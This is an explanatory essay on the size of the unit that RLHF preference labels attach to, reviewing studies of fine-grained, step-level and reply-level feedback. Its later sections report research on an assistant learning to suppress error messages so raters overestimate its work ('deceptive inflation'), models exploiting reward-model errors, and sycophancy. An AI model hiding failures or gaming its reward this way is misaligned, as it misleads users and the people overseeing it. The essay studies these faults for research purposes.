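# What Unit of Behavior Should Human Preference Judgments Be Attached To?

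## What does it mean to attach a judgment to a unit of behavior?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This gives it a command of language but doesn't make it much of an assistant. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A large model with only this first training gives the name George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. A model of the same size that has had further training stops after giving the name and the dates of his two terms.

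Part of that further training relies on human judgment. People compare pieces of the model's writing and say which they prefer, and training then makes writing of the preferred kind more likely. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a larger process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In his account, RLHF mainly contributes style and preferences that are hard to put into numbers.

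Every human preference judgment is about some stretch of behavior, called the *unit of judgment*. A rater can mark a sentence, choose between two replies, grade a whole conversation, or report weeks later how things turned out. The choice of unit depends partly on technical considerations and partly on what a person can assess.

### RLHF in three steps

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) laid out the procedure in a simple setting, summarizing Reddit posts.

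The first step in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) was to collect comparisons. A labeler read a post and two candidate summaries and picked the better one; the released dataset holds 64,832 such choices. There is a practical reason to ask for a choice instead of a score. In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that people had trouble giving consistent, fine-grained absolute scores. Tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

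The next step is to fit a *reward model*, a second model whose job is to predict the labelers' choices. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r, for any piece of text. The link between these numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives reply A a score of 1.5 and reply B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings corresponding to a probability that the stronger player wins.

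Fitting the model means adjusting its scores until its predictions match the recorded choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the labeler picked A. If the labeler picked B, the penalty is about 1.31, and the training step lowers A's score and raises B's. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would yield the same prediction. The zero point is a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their data had an average score of zero.

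The last step is to train the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Using the reward model instead of human labelers makes the method affordable, but it also means the language model is trained on the reward model's errors. Because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew as the language model moved away from its starting point. They could then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

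### What the rater sees, what the label is about, and what training reinforces

This procedure requires someone to decide how much of the interaction the rater sees, how much of it the label applies to, and how much of it the algorithm makes more or less likely as a result. The last of these is the *unit of credit*. These decisions are easy to mistake for a single one, but each can cover a different amount of the interaction.

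Raters can see more behavior than they label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents about 40,000 human comparisons gathered for the chip maker NVIDIA. Each rater reads a conversation between a user and an assistant, with 3.5 turns of context on average and at most 2,000 words, followed by two versions of the assistant's final reply. The rater then says which version is better and by how much (slightly better, better, much better), or marks neither as valid. The guidelines tell raters to evaluate only the final assistant turn. If the conversation opens with nonsense, they are to judge how well the reply deals with it. Both versions follow the same history, so an earlier mistake can affect the label only through how each version handles it.

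The guidelines also tell raters to treat each conversation as self-contained, so the assistant cannot refer to earlier conversations with the same user. Raters may, however, assume that the conversation will continue, since the best reply is sometimes a clarifying question. A label on one reply can therefore reflect the rater's guess about later turns.

Raters can take part in a whole conversation and still label one reply at a time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes data collection in which raters played the user. At each of the assistant's turns, they saw two possible replies and chose one to continue the conversation with, so each dialogue produced several labels.

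The difference between the unit that is labeled and the unit that receives credit is harder to see, because it lies inside the algorithm. For example, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several replies to the same prompt and scores each one. It then computes each reply's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Replies that score above the average have a positive advantage, and every token in a reply receives the same advantage. GRPO then weights each token separately by dividing its probability under the current model by its probability under the slightly older version that wrote the reply.

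Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected to this mixture in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. They argue that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward", and since the reward belongs to the whole reply, they also compute one ratio for the whole reply. In their experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, training was steady and reached better scores than GRPO with the same compute. Their rewards came from automatic checks of answers, not from human raters, but with either source, two algorithms can take identical scores and reinforce units of different sizes. They also offer a variant that allows a different advantage for each token, intended for multi-turn conversations.

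### How the whole reply became the usual unit

In early work on learning from preferences, people often compared complete runs of a system's behavior. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), raters instead compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari gameplay. A comparison typically took three to five seconds. The researchers gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work on complete runs, with less than ten times the human effort.

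Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length based on how long raters took to compare clips. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time grew in proportion to the clip, and they aimed for the shortest length at which this happened. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. Single frames worked poorly on the robot tasks, where matching the results from clips would have taken many more comparisons. In the game Qbert, the system never got past the first level when it learned from real human feedback, and they suspected that short clips of that game were confusing to judge.

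In this work, label and credit were already attached to different units. Raters judged clips, but the reward model gave a number to every time step, and a clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula was the sum of those numbers. Training then used the separate numbers, although no rater had judged an individual step. The fitting procedure could spread each verdict over the steps in whatever way best explained all the verdicts together. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), steps that often occur in preferred clips end up with high rewards.

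With text, the clip gave way to the finished piece. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four continuations of a passage from a book, each only 24 tokens long, or four summaries of an article, and asked for the best. Offering four options spread the cost of reading the passage over more candidates. Stiennon and colleagues went on to pairs of whole summaries, most of them no longer than a couple of sentences. Their reward model scored only the complete summary and gave nothing at intermediate points, although the language model still produced, and the algorithm still updated, one token at a time. (How a single number for the whole can say anything about particular tokens is a difficulty in its own right.)

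Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to many kinds of replies. They trained their model, InstructGPT, on prompts from OpenAI customers asking for stories, answers, rewrites and lists of ideas. A labeler ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons from a single reading of the prompt. During the reinforcement learning step, the system drew a random customer prompt, the model wrote one reply, the reward model returned one number, and the episode ended. Researchers call this a *bandit* setting, after the slot machine, because each episode consists of one action and one reward, with no later action that depends on the first.

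The labelers in that setting did not see what the customer did with the reply, which limited what they could judge. Early in the project, they also marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. They replaced it with questions that a labeler could answer by reading the output, such as whether it contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

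The whole reply then became the default, mostly for practical reasons. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a trade-off in the size of the unit. A large unit gives the rater context and covers much behavior with one label, but leaves it unclear which part led to the judgment. A small unit is easier to learn from but tedious to label. A reply falls somewhere in between. People also already know how to read and assess a reply, and nobody has to choose where it begins and ends.

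Replies are also easy to compare fairly. A developer can sample any number of replies to the same prompt, so that only the reply differs. In contrast, the clips that Christiano and colleagues used generally started from different situations, which made the raters' choices harder to interpret.

Treating the entire reply as one action also simplifies training, because in this bandit setting the algorithm does not need to learn how the world responds to the reply. When the unit covers several turns, the algorithm must account for the user's next message, which depends on what the assistant has just said. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on longer interactions, distinguishes between fixed histories and live ones. A stored transcript holds only the messages the user sent in answer to the replies actually given. It lacks the next message for any other reply,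 so training on whole conversations needs a live or simulated user to supply it.

The default unit has kept the same name but become longer. The first continuations were 24 tokens long. Replies in HelpSteer3-Preference average about 1,700 characters, or about 2,100 for replies about code, so a rater's single choice now covers several paragraphs.

### An example: a quarrel with a friend

An invented case makes the alternatives easier to compare. Ruth has fallen out with her friend Tess, who told a mutual acquaintance that Ruth was planning to leave her job. Ruth turns to an AI assistant four times over three weeks, starting a new conversation each time.

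In the first conversation, Ruth describes what happened and asks whether she is right to be angry. The assistant says that a breach of confidence is serious and helps her write to Tess. Four days later she pastes in Tess's short answer and asks what it means, and the assistant says it sounds defensive. In the second week she wonders whether to skip a dinner that Tess will attend. The assistant gives reasons on both sides and adds that she does not owe anyone her presence. In the third week she wants to tell Tess that she needs a long break from the friendship, and the assistant drafts a polite message. Ruth thanks the assistant each time.

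A developer who wants a human judgment of all this could put quite different questions to the judge:

| Unit of judgment | What the judge has to go on | What the judge has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The remark that Tess's answer sounds defensive, with the text around it | Do the words that Ruth pasted in support this reading? |
| Reply | Ruth's question about the dinner and two alternative replies to it | Which reply is the better answer to this message? |
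| Conversation | One of the four conversations, from first message to last | Taken as a whole, did the assistant help Ruth think the matter through? Did it ask what Tess's side might be? |
| Outcome | Ruth's own account two months later, with or without the transcripts | Are the two friends speaking? Is Ruth glad that she sent the last message? |

Even the conversation-level judge in this table reads only one conversation at a time, so it can't tell that the same person came back four times about the same friend without a record linking the four conversations. A rater following the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines would treat the request for a farewell message as though nothing had come before it.

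The table also doesn't specify who the judge is. A hired rater can answer the first three questions from the text. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their labelers hadn't written the prompts and so could misread what the customer wanted. Ruth knows what she wanted, but she was angry when she asked. Only someone who knows what happened in Ruth's life after the conversations can answer the outcome question. If that question is whether Ruth and Tess are speaking, Tess could answer it as well as Ruth could.

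## What do human marks on words, sentences and reasoning steps add?

Suppose Ruth's assistant misreads Tess's message in one sentence and gives sound advice in the next five. A rater who prefers a different reply hasn't told the developer which sentence was the problem. Raters can identify it directly by highlighting or correcting a passage, or by labeling each step in a piece of reasoning.

### Three kinds of error at three sizes

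Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tried this on answers to factual questions. A small language model received a question and some Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer of about a hundred words. Crowd workers then looked for three kinds of error, each tied to a unit of a different size:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, labeled by sub-sentence (a stretch between commas or semicolons);
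- claims that the passages contradict or don't support, labeled by sentence;
- missing information, labeled for the whole answer.

The researchers chose these sizes after seeing where workers agreed. Two workers marked each of 300 answers. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed on whether a sub-sentence contained irrelevant material in 83% of cases and on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92%. Agreement on missing information was 85%. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. Conditions also favored agreement, since the researchers had picked 15 workers from about 70 test submissions and gave them a human-written answer for reference.

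A separate reward model learned to predict each kind of mark. The relevance model gives +1 to a sub-sentence it considers clean and −1 to any other, and the factuality model does the same for sentences. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single number, which it learns from pairs of answers through the Bradley-Terry formula. During training, the reward at each token is

reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factuality + 0.3 × completeness − penalty

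where each score counts only at the token that ends a unit of its size. The penalty is the usual one for moving away from the starting model.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. They count the first sentence of the model's answer as relevant but false, so it earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The next sentence is relevant and true and earns 0.8, and the complete answer earns another 0.3. An ordinary preference reward model gives the same answer a single score of −0.35, which doesn't separate the true sentence from the false one.

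The same workers also ranked whole answers, which also took about six minutes per question. On 200 test questions, the model trained on marks made fewer factual errors and fewer relevance errors than the model trained on rankings. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. Compared with the starting model, training on rankings also reduced false statements, but it increased irrelevant and repetitive text.

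The result for overall quality is weaker. Workers preferred the mark-trained model's answer in 61 cases (30.5%) and the ranking-trained model's in 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. Still, the mark-trained model did at least as well on overall preference, which is what the ranking-trained model had learned from, and that is some evidence in favor of marks.

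It is also hard to say how much of the benefit comes from the smaller unit. The completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the preference model, although both score whole answers. Part of the improvement therefore seems to come from asking people a narrower question. A second experiment in the same paper, which looked only at toxicity, isolates the effect of unit size better. The researchers scored text either after every sentence or once at the end. Scoring every sentence reduced average toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for a single score. However, the scores came from an automatic classifier trained on human ratings of other text, so nobody had marked these sentences.

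Wu and colleagues also removed one reward model at a time. Without the relevance model, average answer length rose from about 102 to 179, as the language model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality model, answers became short and often wrong. For example, when asked how much it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship Costa Concordia, the language model answered $2 billion, the passage's figure for the entire disaster. Without the completeness model, answers were accurate and concise but left out relevant information, so labels on parts of an answer still had to be combined with a label on the whole answer.

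### From marks to corrections

There are good reasons not to ask people to judge units much smaller than these. Even a full word such as "defensive" can't be judged a good or bad choice until the surrounding text shows what it describes. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, argue that tokens often lack meaning on their own and that even people find them difficult and subjective to label. They prefer sentences, but they infer their sentence scores from labels on whole replies.

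Most tokens also give a rater little to judge. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, describes most of the tokens in a typical reply as filler. But a single token can contain the whole error. In one of his test cases, a model lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers as 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 13, 21, 34, with 10 in place of 8. A rater would mark only the 10, but has to add the two numbers before it to see that it is wrong.

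Editing can produce token labels without anyone judging individual tokens. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), an annotator improves the worse of two replies with as few changes as possible. Comparing the two versions shows which words changed. The reward model scores every token, and a reply's score is the average of its token scores. The model learns, again through the Bradley-Terry formula, to score the edited version above the original.

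If both versions are T tokens long and the unchanged tokens keep the same scores, those scores cancel out. What remains is

penalty = −log σ((sum of new tokens' scores − sum of replaced tokens' scores) / T)

Training can reduce this penalty only by raising the scores of the new words and lowering the scores of the words they replaced. If an editor changes "defensive" to "brief" in the assistant's reading of Tess's message, the penalty depends only on the scores of those two words.

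The cancellation fails when an edit changes the length of the reply, as supplying missing information does. Suppose the editor adds ten tokens to a reply of 40. A shared token then counts for 1/50 of the new score and 1/40 of the old one, so training pushes its score down slightly even though the editor found no fault with it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that their way of allocating rewards works.

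The method was tested in AlpacaFarm, a simulated environment for studying learning from feedback. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with token scores beat a fixed reference model in 51.6% of comparisons, against 46.5% for standard RLHF, a gain of 5.1 percentage points. A model trained on the same edits but with one score per reply reached 51.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from the edited pairs. The extra 0.4 points from token scores is well inside the stated error of 1.8 points. No people took part in the experiment. The language model Claude-2 made the edits and Claude picked the winners, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with human edits, though it accepts them.

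In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) gave human annotators an easier job than editing. Annotators read long answers based on a document, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked boxes to explain why. The model that had written the answer then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each rewrite produced a pair of nearly identical answers, and training taught the model to prefer the later one. The 277 answers yielded 1,303 such pairs.

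Human judges gave the resulting model an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary choices between two answers. On the usual chess scale, that gap means winning about 73% of comparisons. The estimate is rough because it rests on 263 comparisons over 40 prompts, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. Training only on the original answer and the final version, with all the corrections made at once, gave a rating of 1612, which is not significantly lower. As in the work of Xu and colleagues, most of the benefit seems to come from giving the model a clearly better version of its own text, and little from splitting the improvement into small steps.

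The marks took little extra time to collect. Annotators needed 455 seconds per pair of answers to highlight passages, give reasons and choose a winner, compared with 419 seconds for the choice alone. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that careful reading takes most of the time in either case.

The dataset's totals work out at roughly 80 words per highlight, so annotators, who could highlight passages of any length, usually chose several sentences. They almost never marked exactly the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the annotators might have accepted each other's marks if asked, and that nobody had asked them to mark every fault. Annotators may therefore have left passages unmarked without approving of them.

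### Labeling the steps of a solution

Mathematics offers a more natural small unit. Each line of a solution either follows from what came before or doesn't, and people can check it without deciding whether they like it. Researchers call labeling these intermediate steps *process supervision*, in contrast to *outcome supervision*, which labels only the final result. ("Outcome" here means the answer to the problem, not what later happens to a user.)

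Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution. All steps before the mark counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, so one mark labeled every step in a solution. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

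The training method had little effect on how often the model's final answers were correct, but a larger effect on the reasoning behind correct answers. A model rewarded only for correct answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. Among solutions with correct answers, 19.8% of the answer-rewarded model's contained at least one reasoning mistake, compared with 11.4% of the other model's. When reward models were added to choose among 96 attempts at each problem, the answer-rewarded system still had a reasoning error rate of 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for a system trained on human solutions and human step labels.

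In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The answer-rewarded model correctly calculates six masks a day, then writes that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", and arrives at the right answer of 12. Checking only the answer would miss the garbled sentence, which would confuse a student trying to learn from the solution.

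These results don't show that human step labels were necessary. Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model solely on whether each solution reached the right answer. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Combined with a model that had imitated human solutions, it reduced reasoning errors to 3.4%. The researchers suspect that a reward model can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where bad steps may more often lead to good results. The error rates are also uncertain. The 3.8% figure is an average across raters. It would be 0.5% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 7.1% if one rater were enough.

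In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped labeling a solution at the first negative step. Neutral steps were technically valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. The training set contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To qualify for the main phase, labelers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

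Lightman and colleagues mostly showed people solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly, because the reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a later simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random.

Their reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60. If one step drops to 0.10 and the other nine stay at 0.95, the score falls to about 0.06.

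Lightman and colleagues tested reward models by having each pick the best of many solutions to the same problem. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it succeeded on 72.9% of questions, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The researchers attribute the advantage to easier credit assignment. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so learning that a solution is wrong gives the model little information. A label on the faulty step shows how far the solution was sound and where it failed.

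This comparison is imperfect because the two reward models learned from different sets of solutions. Human labels were too expensive for a controlled version, so Lightman and colleagues used their large step-trained model to label data for smaller ones. Step labels then did better at every quantity of data. The cleanest evidence for human step labels therefore comes from labels produced by a model that had learned from humans. The researchers also never trained the model that wrote the solutions against these rewards, so their results on choosing among solutions don't show whether the labels would teach a model to write better ones.

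### After the spread of automatic answer checking

Developers of reasoning models have since found a cheaper source of rewards in programs that check answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model trained this way by reinforcement learning. Simple rules compared its mathematical answers with known solutions, and test cases checked its code. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, with no human labels on the reasoning.

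DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks, including ones that score steps. Its researchers had found that, in large training runs, the language model learned to exploit a reward model's errors, and that retraining the reward model took substantial resources. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts two further reasons from DeepSeek's report, that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

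Checking only answers misses faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer. Of 996 solutions with correct answers in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 had poor scores for their reasoning. Proofs also often have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a return to judging the reasoning itself, with a model trained to find faults in complete proofs. The resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

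People increasingly check the automatic checkers. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) hired mathematicians to label all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that leading models had written to recent olympiad problems. The work took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. The mathematicians graded more strictly than Lightman and colleagues, marking a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or didn't justify a result it used.

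An open step-level reward model scored 37.3 at finding the first error on this benchmark, down from 78.3 on an older one. Weak checkers tended to mark nearly every step as correct. The strongest, GPT-5, reached a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on individual steps. The labels also show that an average over steps is a poor measure of whether a whole proof is correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were free of errors.

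Step labels for training now come from several sources, including human annotators, formal proof checkers and sampled continuations (*LeanPRM*, 2026). With sampled continuations, a program completes the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Automatic labels are attractive mainly because they cost less. *ScalePRM* (2025) notes that human labels are expensive, while most automatic methods need only a known answer. Automatic labels can still be worse than human ones, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

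Human audits give some idea of how much worse automatic labels are. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) inspected 450 automatic labels on steps in writing software tests and corrected 46 of them. In *PRO-Step* (2026), on models that search for information before answering, hand labels for 50 runs matched the labeling model's on 84% of steps. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), on data analysis, human experts checked the AI labeler's explanations of errors and a sample of its labels before it was used at scale.

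Outside mathematics, it is less clear what a correct step is. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that when a model acts as an agent, the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut, and developers have to estimate it from the outcome. A second audit in *PRO-Step*, by another AI model, shows the same difficulty. The auditing model's agreement with the labeling model, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.82 on answers but only 0.12 on reasoning steps, where the question was whether a step added "new useful information". Both raters were models, but people would probably disagree on this question too.

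### Faults with and without a location

Small units work best when the fault lies in particular words that a rater can check against something definite, such as a source for a factual claim or the previous steps for a reasoning step. Relevance is harder to check. When Wu and colleagues examined 20 mistakes by their relevance model, every one involved background information that was related to the question but didn't answer it. Whether such a sentence belongs depends on the rest of the answer and on how much the reader wants to know.

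Another argument for judging actions one at a time is safety. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximize a user's overall satisfaction, which could succeed by steering the user toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If raters judge each action separately, as they see it at the time, a later change in the user's preferences doesn't increase the assistant's reward, so training gives it no incentive to seek such changes. The assistant may still cause them by accident, and the labels wouldn't reveal them.

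Omissions are harder to mark because there is no text to attach the mark to. Wu and colleagues' workers found missing information in 75% of the answers they labeled, and recorded it by marking sentences in the Wikipedia passages that the answer should have used. They could do this because the passages contained most of what a good answer might include. A rater reading the assistant's first reply to Ruth would have no such passages. The rater could accept that a breach of confidence is serious and find nothing wrong with the message the assistant helped her write. No sentence in the reply could be marked to show that the assistant failed to ask for Tess's side of the story.

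CH-Wang and colleagues gave their annotators checkboxes for complaints that a passage is too one-sided, feels incomplete or has the wrong tone, so people can attach these faults to a passage if asked. But the mark may only show where a correction could go. If five sentences all take Ruth's side, an editor could add Tess's point of view after any of them, and two careful raters might reasonably mark different ones. CH-Wang and colleagues separately asked what annotators liked or disliked about each answer as a whole. They expect that advice, therapy and social conversation would need a different set of reasons from the one they developed for document-based answers.

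Some faults appear only when sentences are taken together. Six compliments to the user in a single reply are sycophantic, even if each would be polite on its own. If the reward is the sum of sentence scores, each of those compliments could still increase it.

When people judge the parts of a response separately, someone has to decide how to combine those judgments into a judgment of the whole. Lightman and colleagues multiply step scores, which suits a proof that a single error can ruin. Xu and colleagues average the scores, and Wu and colleagues use a weighted sum. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, average answer length rose from 75 to 110, and the answers became more complete but less focused. They set the balance between completeness and focus by choosing the weights, whereas in an ordinary comparison of two replies the rater decides it.

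## What does a verdict on a single reply show, and what does it miss?

Suppose the assistant writes two replies to Ruth's first message. Both tell her that her anger makes sense, but only one also asks what Tess might have had in mind. A rater who reads them side by side can see the omission, which marks on individual sentences would not capture. An ingratiating tone is also easier to notice next to a plainer version.

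When two replies follow the same conversation history, a consistent preference for one must come from the reply itself. But when feedback comes from separate conversations, a user who praises a reply may be reacting to that reply, to something the assistant wrote five turns earlier, or to having asked an easy question.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason paired replies simplify credit assignment, and they tried to measure the advantage. They took a public set of comparisons, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labeled it 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these separate replies was 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on pairs, and the difference became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. The advantage of pairs is probably larger than this test found, because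 differences between conversations can affect the labels in feedback from ordinary use. They had little chance to do so here, since the raters had compared two replies to the same message before the researchers separated them.

Even a clean comparison needs a rater who has a preference. Drawing on behavioral research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often make up a preference on the spot when asked about unfamiliar or value-laden matters, and that this preference can change with the wording of the question or the order of the options. They consider comparisons safer when one reply is clearly better. For example, a reply that quotes Tess's message correctly is clearly better than one that misquotes it, but it is harder to have a settled view on whether Ruth should go to the dinner.

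### What the rater has to guess

Advice is good or bad largely because of what it leads to. To compare two replies about the dinner, a rater has to imagine what Ruth would do after reading each one and how Tess would react. (The value of a clarifying question is hard to judge for the same reason, since it helps only in later turns.) The reply can also influence what the rater imagines. If it says that a polite message will bring Ruth some peace, the rater can easily picture that result, whether or not it is likely.

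*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what happens when raters see only part of what an AI system did. In its model, the rater forms beliefs about the hidden part and judges the system's behavior by its expected value under those beliefs. Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the system to do what looks best to the rater.

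Their main example is an assistant that installs software. It has already installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point to the user, and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The rater reads only a log of the installation. The assistant can run the installation normally, so that any error appears in the log, or add a command that suppresses error messages. We assume here that hiding a failure subtracts one more point.

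| What happened | Value to the user | What the log contains | Value the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | Driver and CUDA both succeeded | 11 |
| Installation failed, error shown | −4 | Driver succeeded, CUDA failed | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −5 | Driver succeeded, nothing about CUDA | −2 |

The −2 in the last row comes from the rater's uncertainty. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the assistant may have hidden a failure (worth −5) or stopped after the driver (worth 1). A rater who considers these equally likely expects −2, and so prefers this log to one that shows the error message.

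If half of all installations succeed, showing errors is worth 3.5 points on average. Hiding them is worth 3 but looks like 4.5 to the rater, so training teaches the assistant to hide them. With these numbers, a rater would prefer showing errors only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. Lang and colleagues trained a small system with a simulated rater, and its behavior switched where the formula predicted.

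They call this *deceptive inflation*. The system scores better by making the rater overestimate the result. The opposite fault, *overjustification*, occurs when the system gives up something valuable to keep the rater from underestimating the result. For example, an assistant with a suspicious rater may produce a long log to prove that an installation worked, even though the user doesn't want the log. Lang and colleagues prove that if the truly best behavior does not look best to the rater, training produces at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

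They also tried a version of RLHF that accounts for the rater's beliefs. It found the best behavior in three of four test cases but failed in the CUDA case above. There, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the rater's choices can't show how much each outcome is worth.

In this example, the hidden part has already happened, whereas the consequences of advice are still to come. The incentive is similar, but the rater of advice is worse off in one respect. Lang and colleagues assume that the system cannot simply tell the rater how things turned out, and they leave aside cases such as an AI asset manager that assures its client of gains that don't exist. A rater reading advice to Ruth is in a similar position to that client, because most of the evidence about what the advice will lead to is the reply itself. Researchers have tried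 postponing the judgment until the rater knows more, an approach called hindsight feedback.

### How a small preference for agreement grows

Raters may also like a reply because it agrees with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this preference in three sets of human comparisons. An AI grader rated how much each reply agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim deserved that agreement. In validation tests, the grader matched human judgments of inappropriate agreement in about 92% of cases. Each percentage below is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the reply that agreed more, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

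| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site, judging replies to their own messages | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreement is right. For example, it is about 14% for valid factual claims in the first two datasets. These results count against the common explanation that models flatter people because raters generally like flattery. But the largest figure in the table is for the situation most like Ruth's, where people judge replies to their own messages and are wrong about a moral or personal matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that the instructions and the choice of judges explain part of the difference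 between datasets. The datasets also contain different claims and replies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who was judging.

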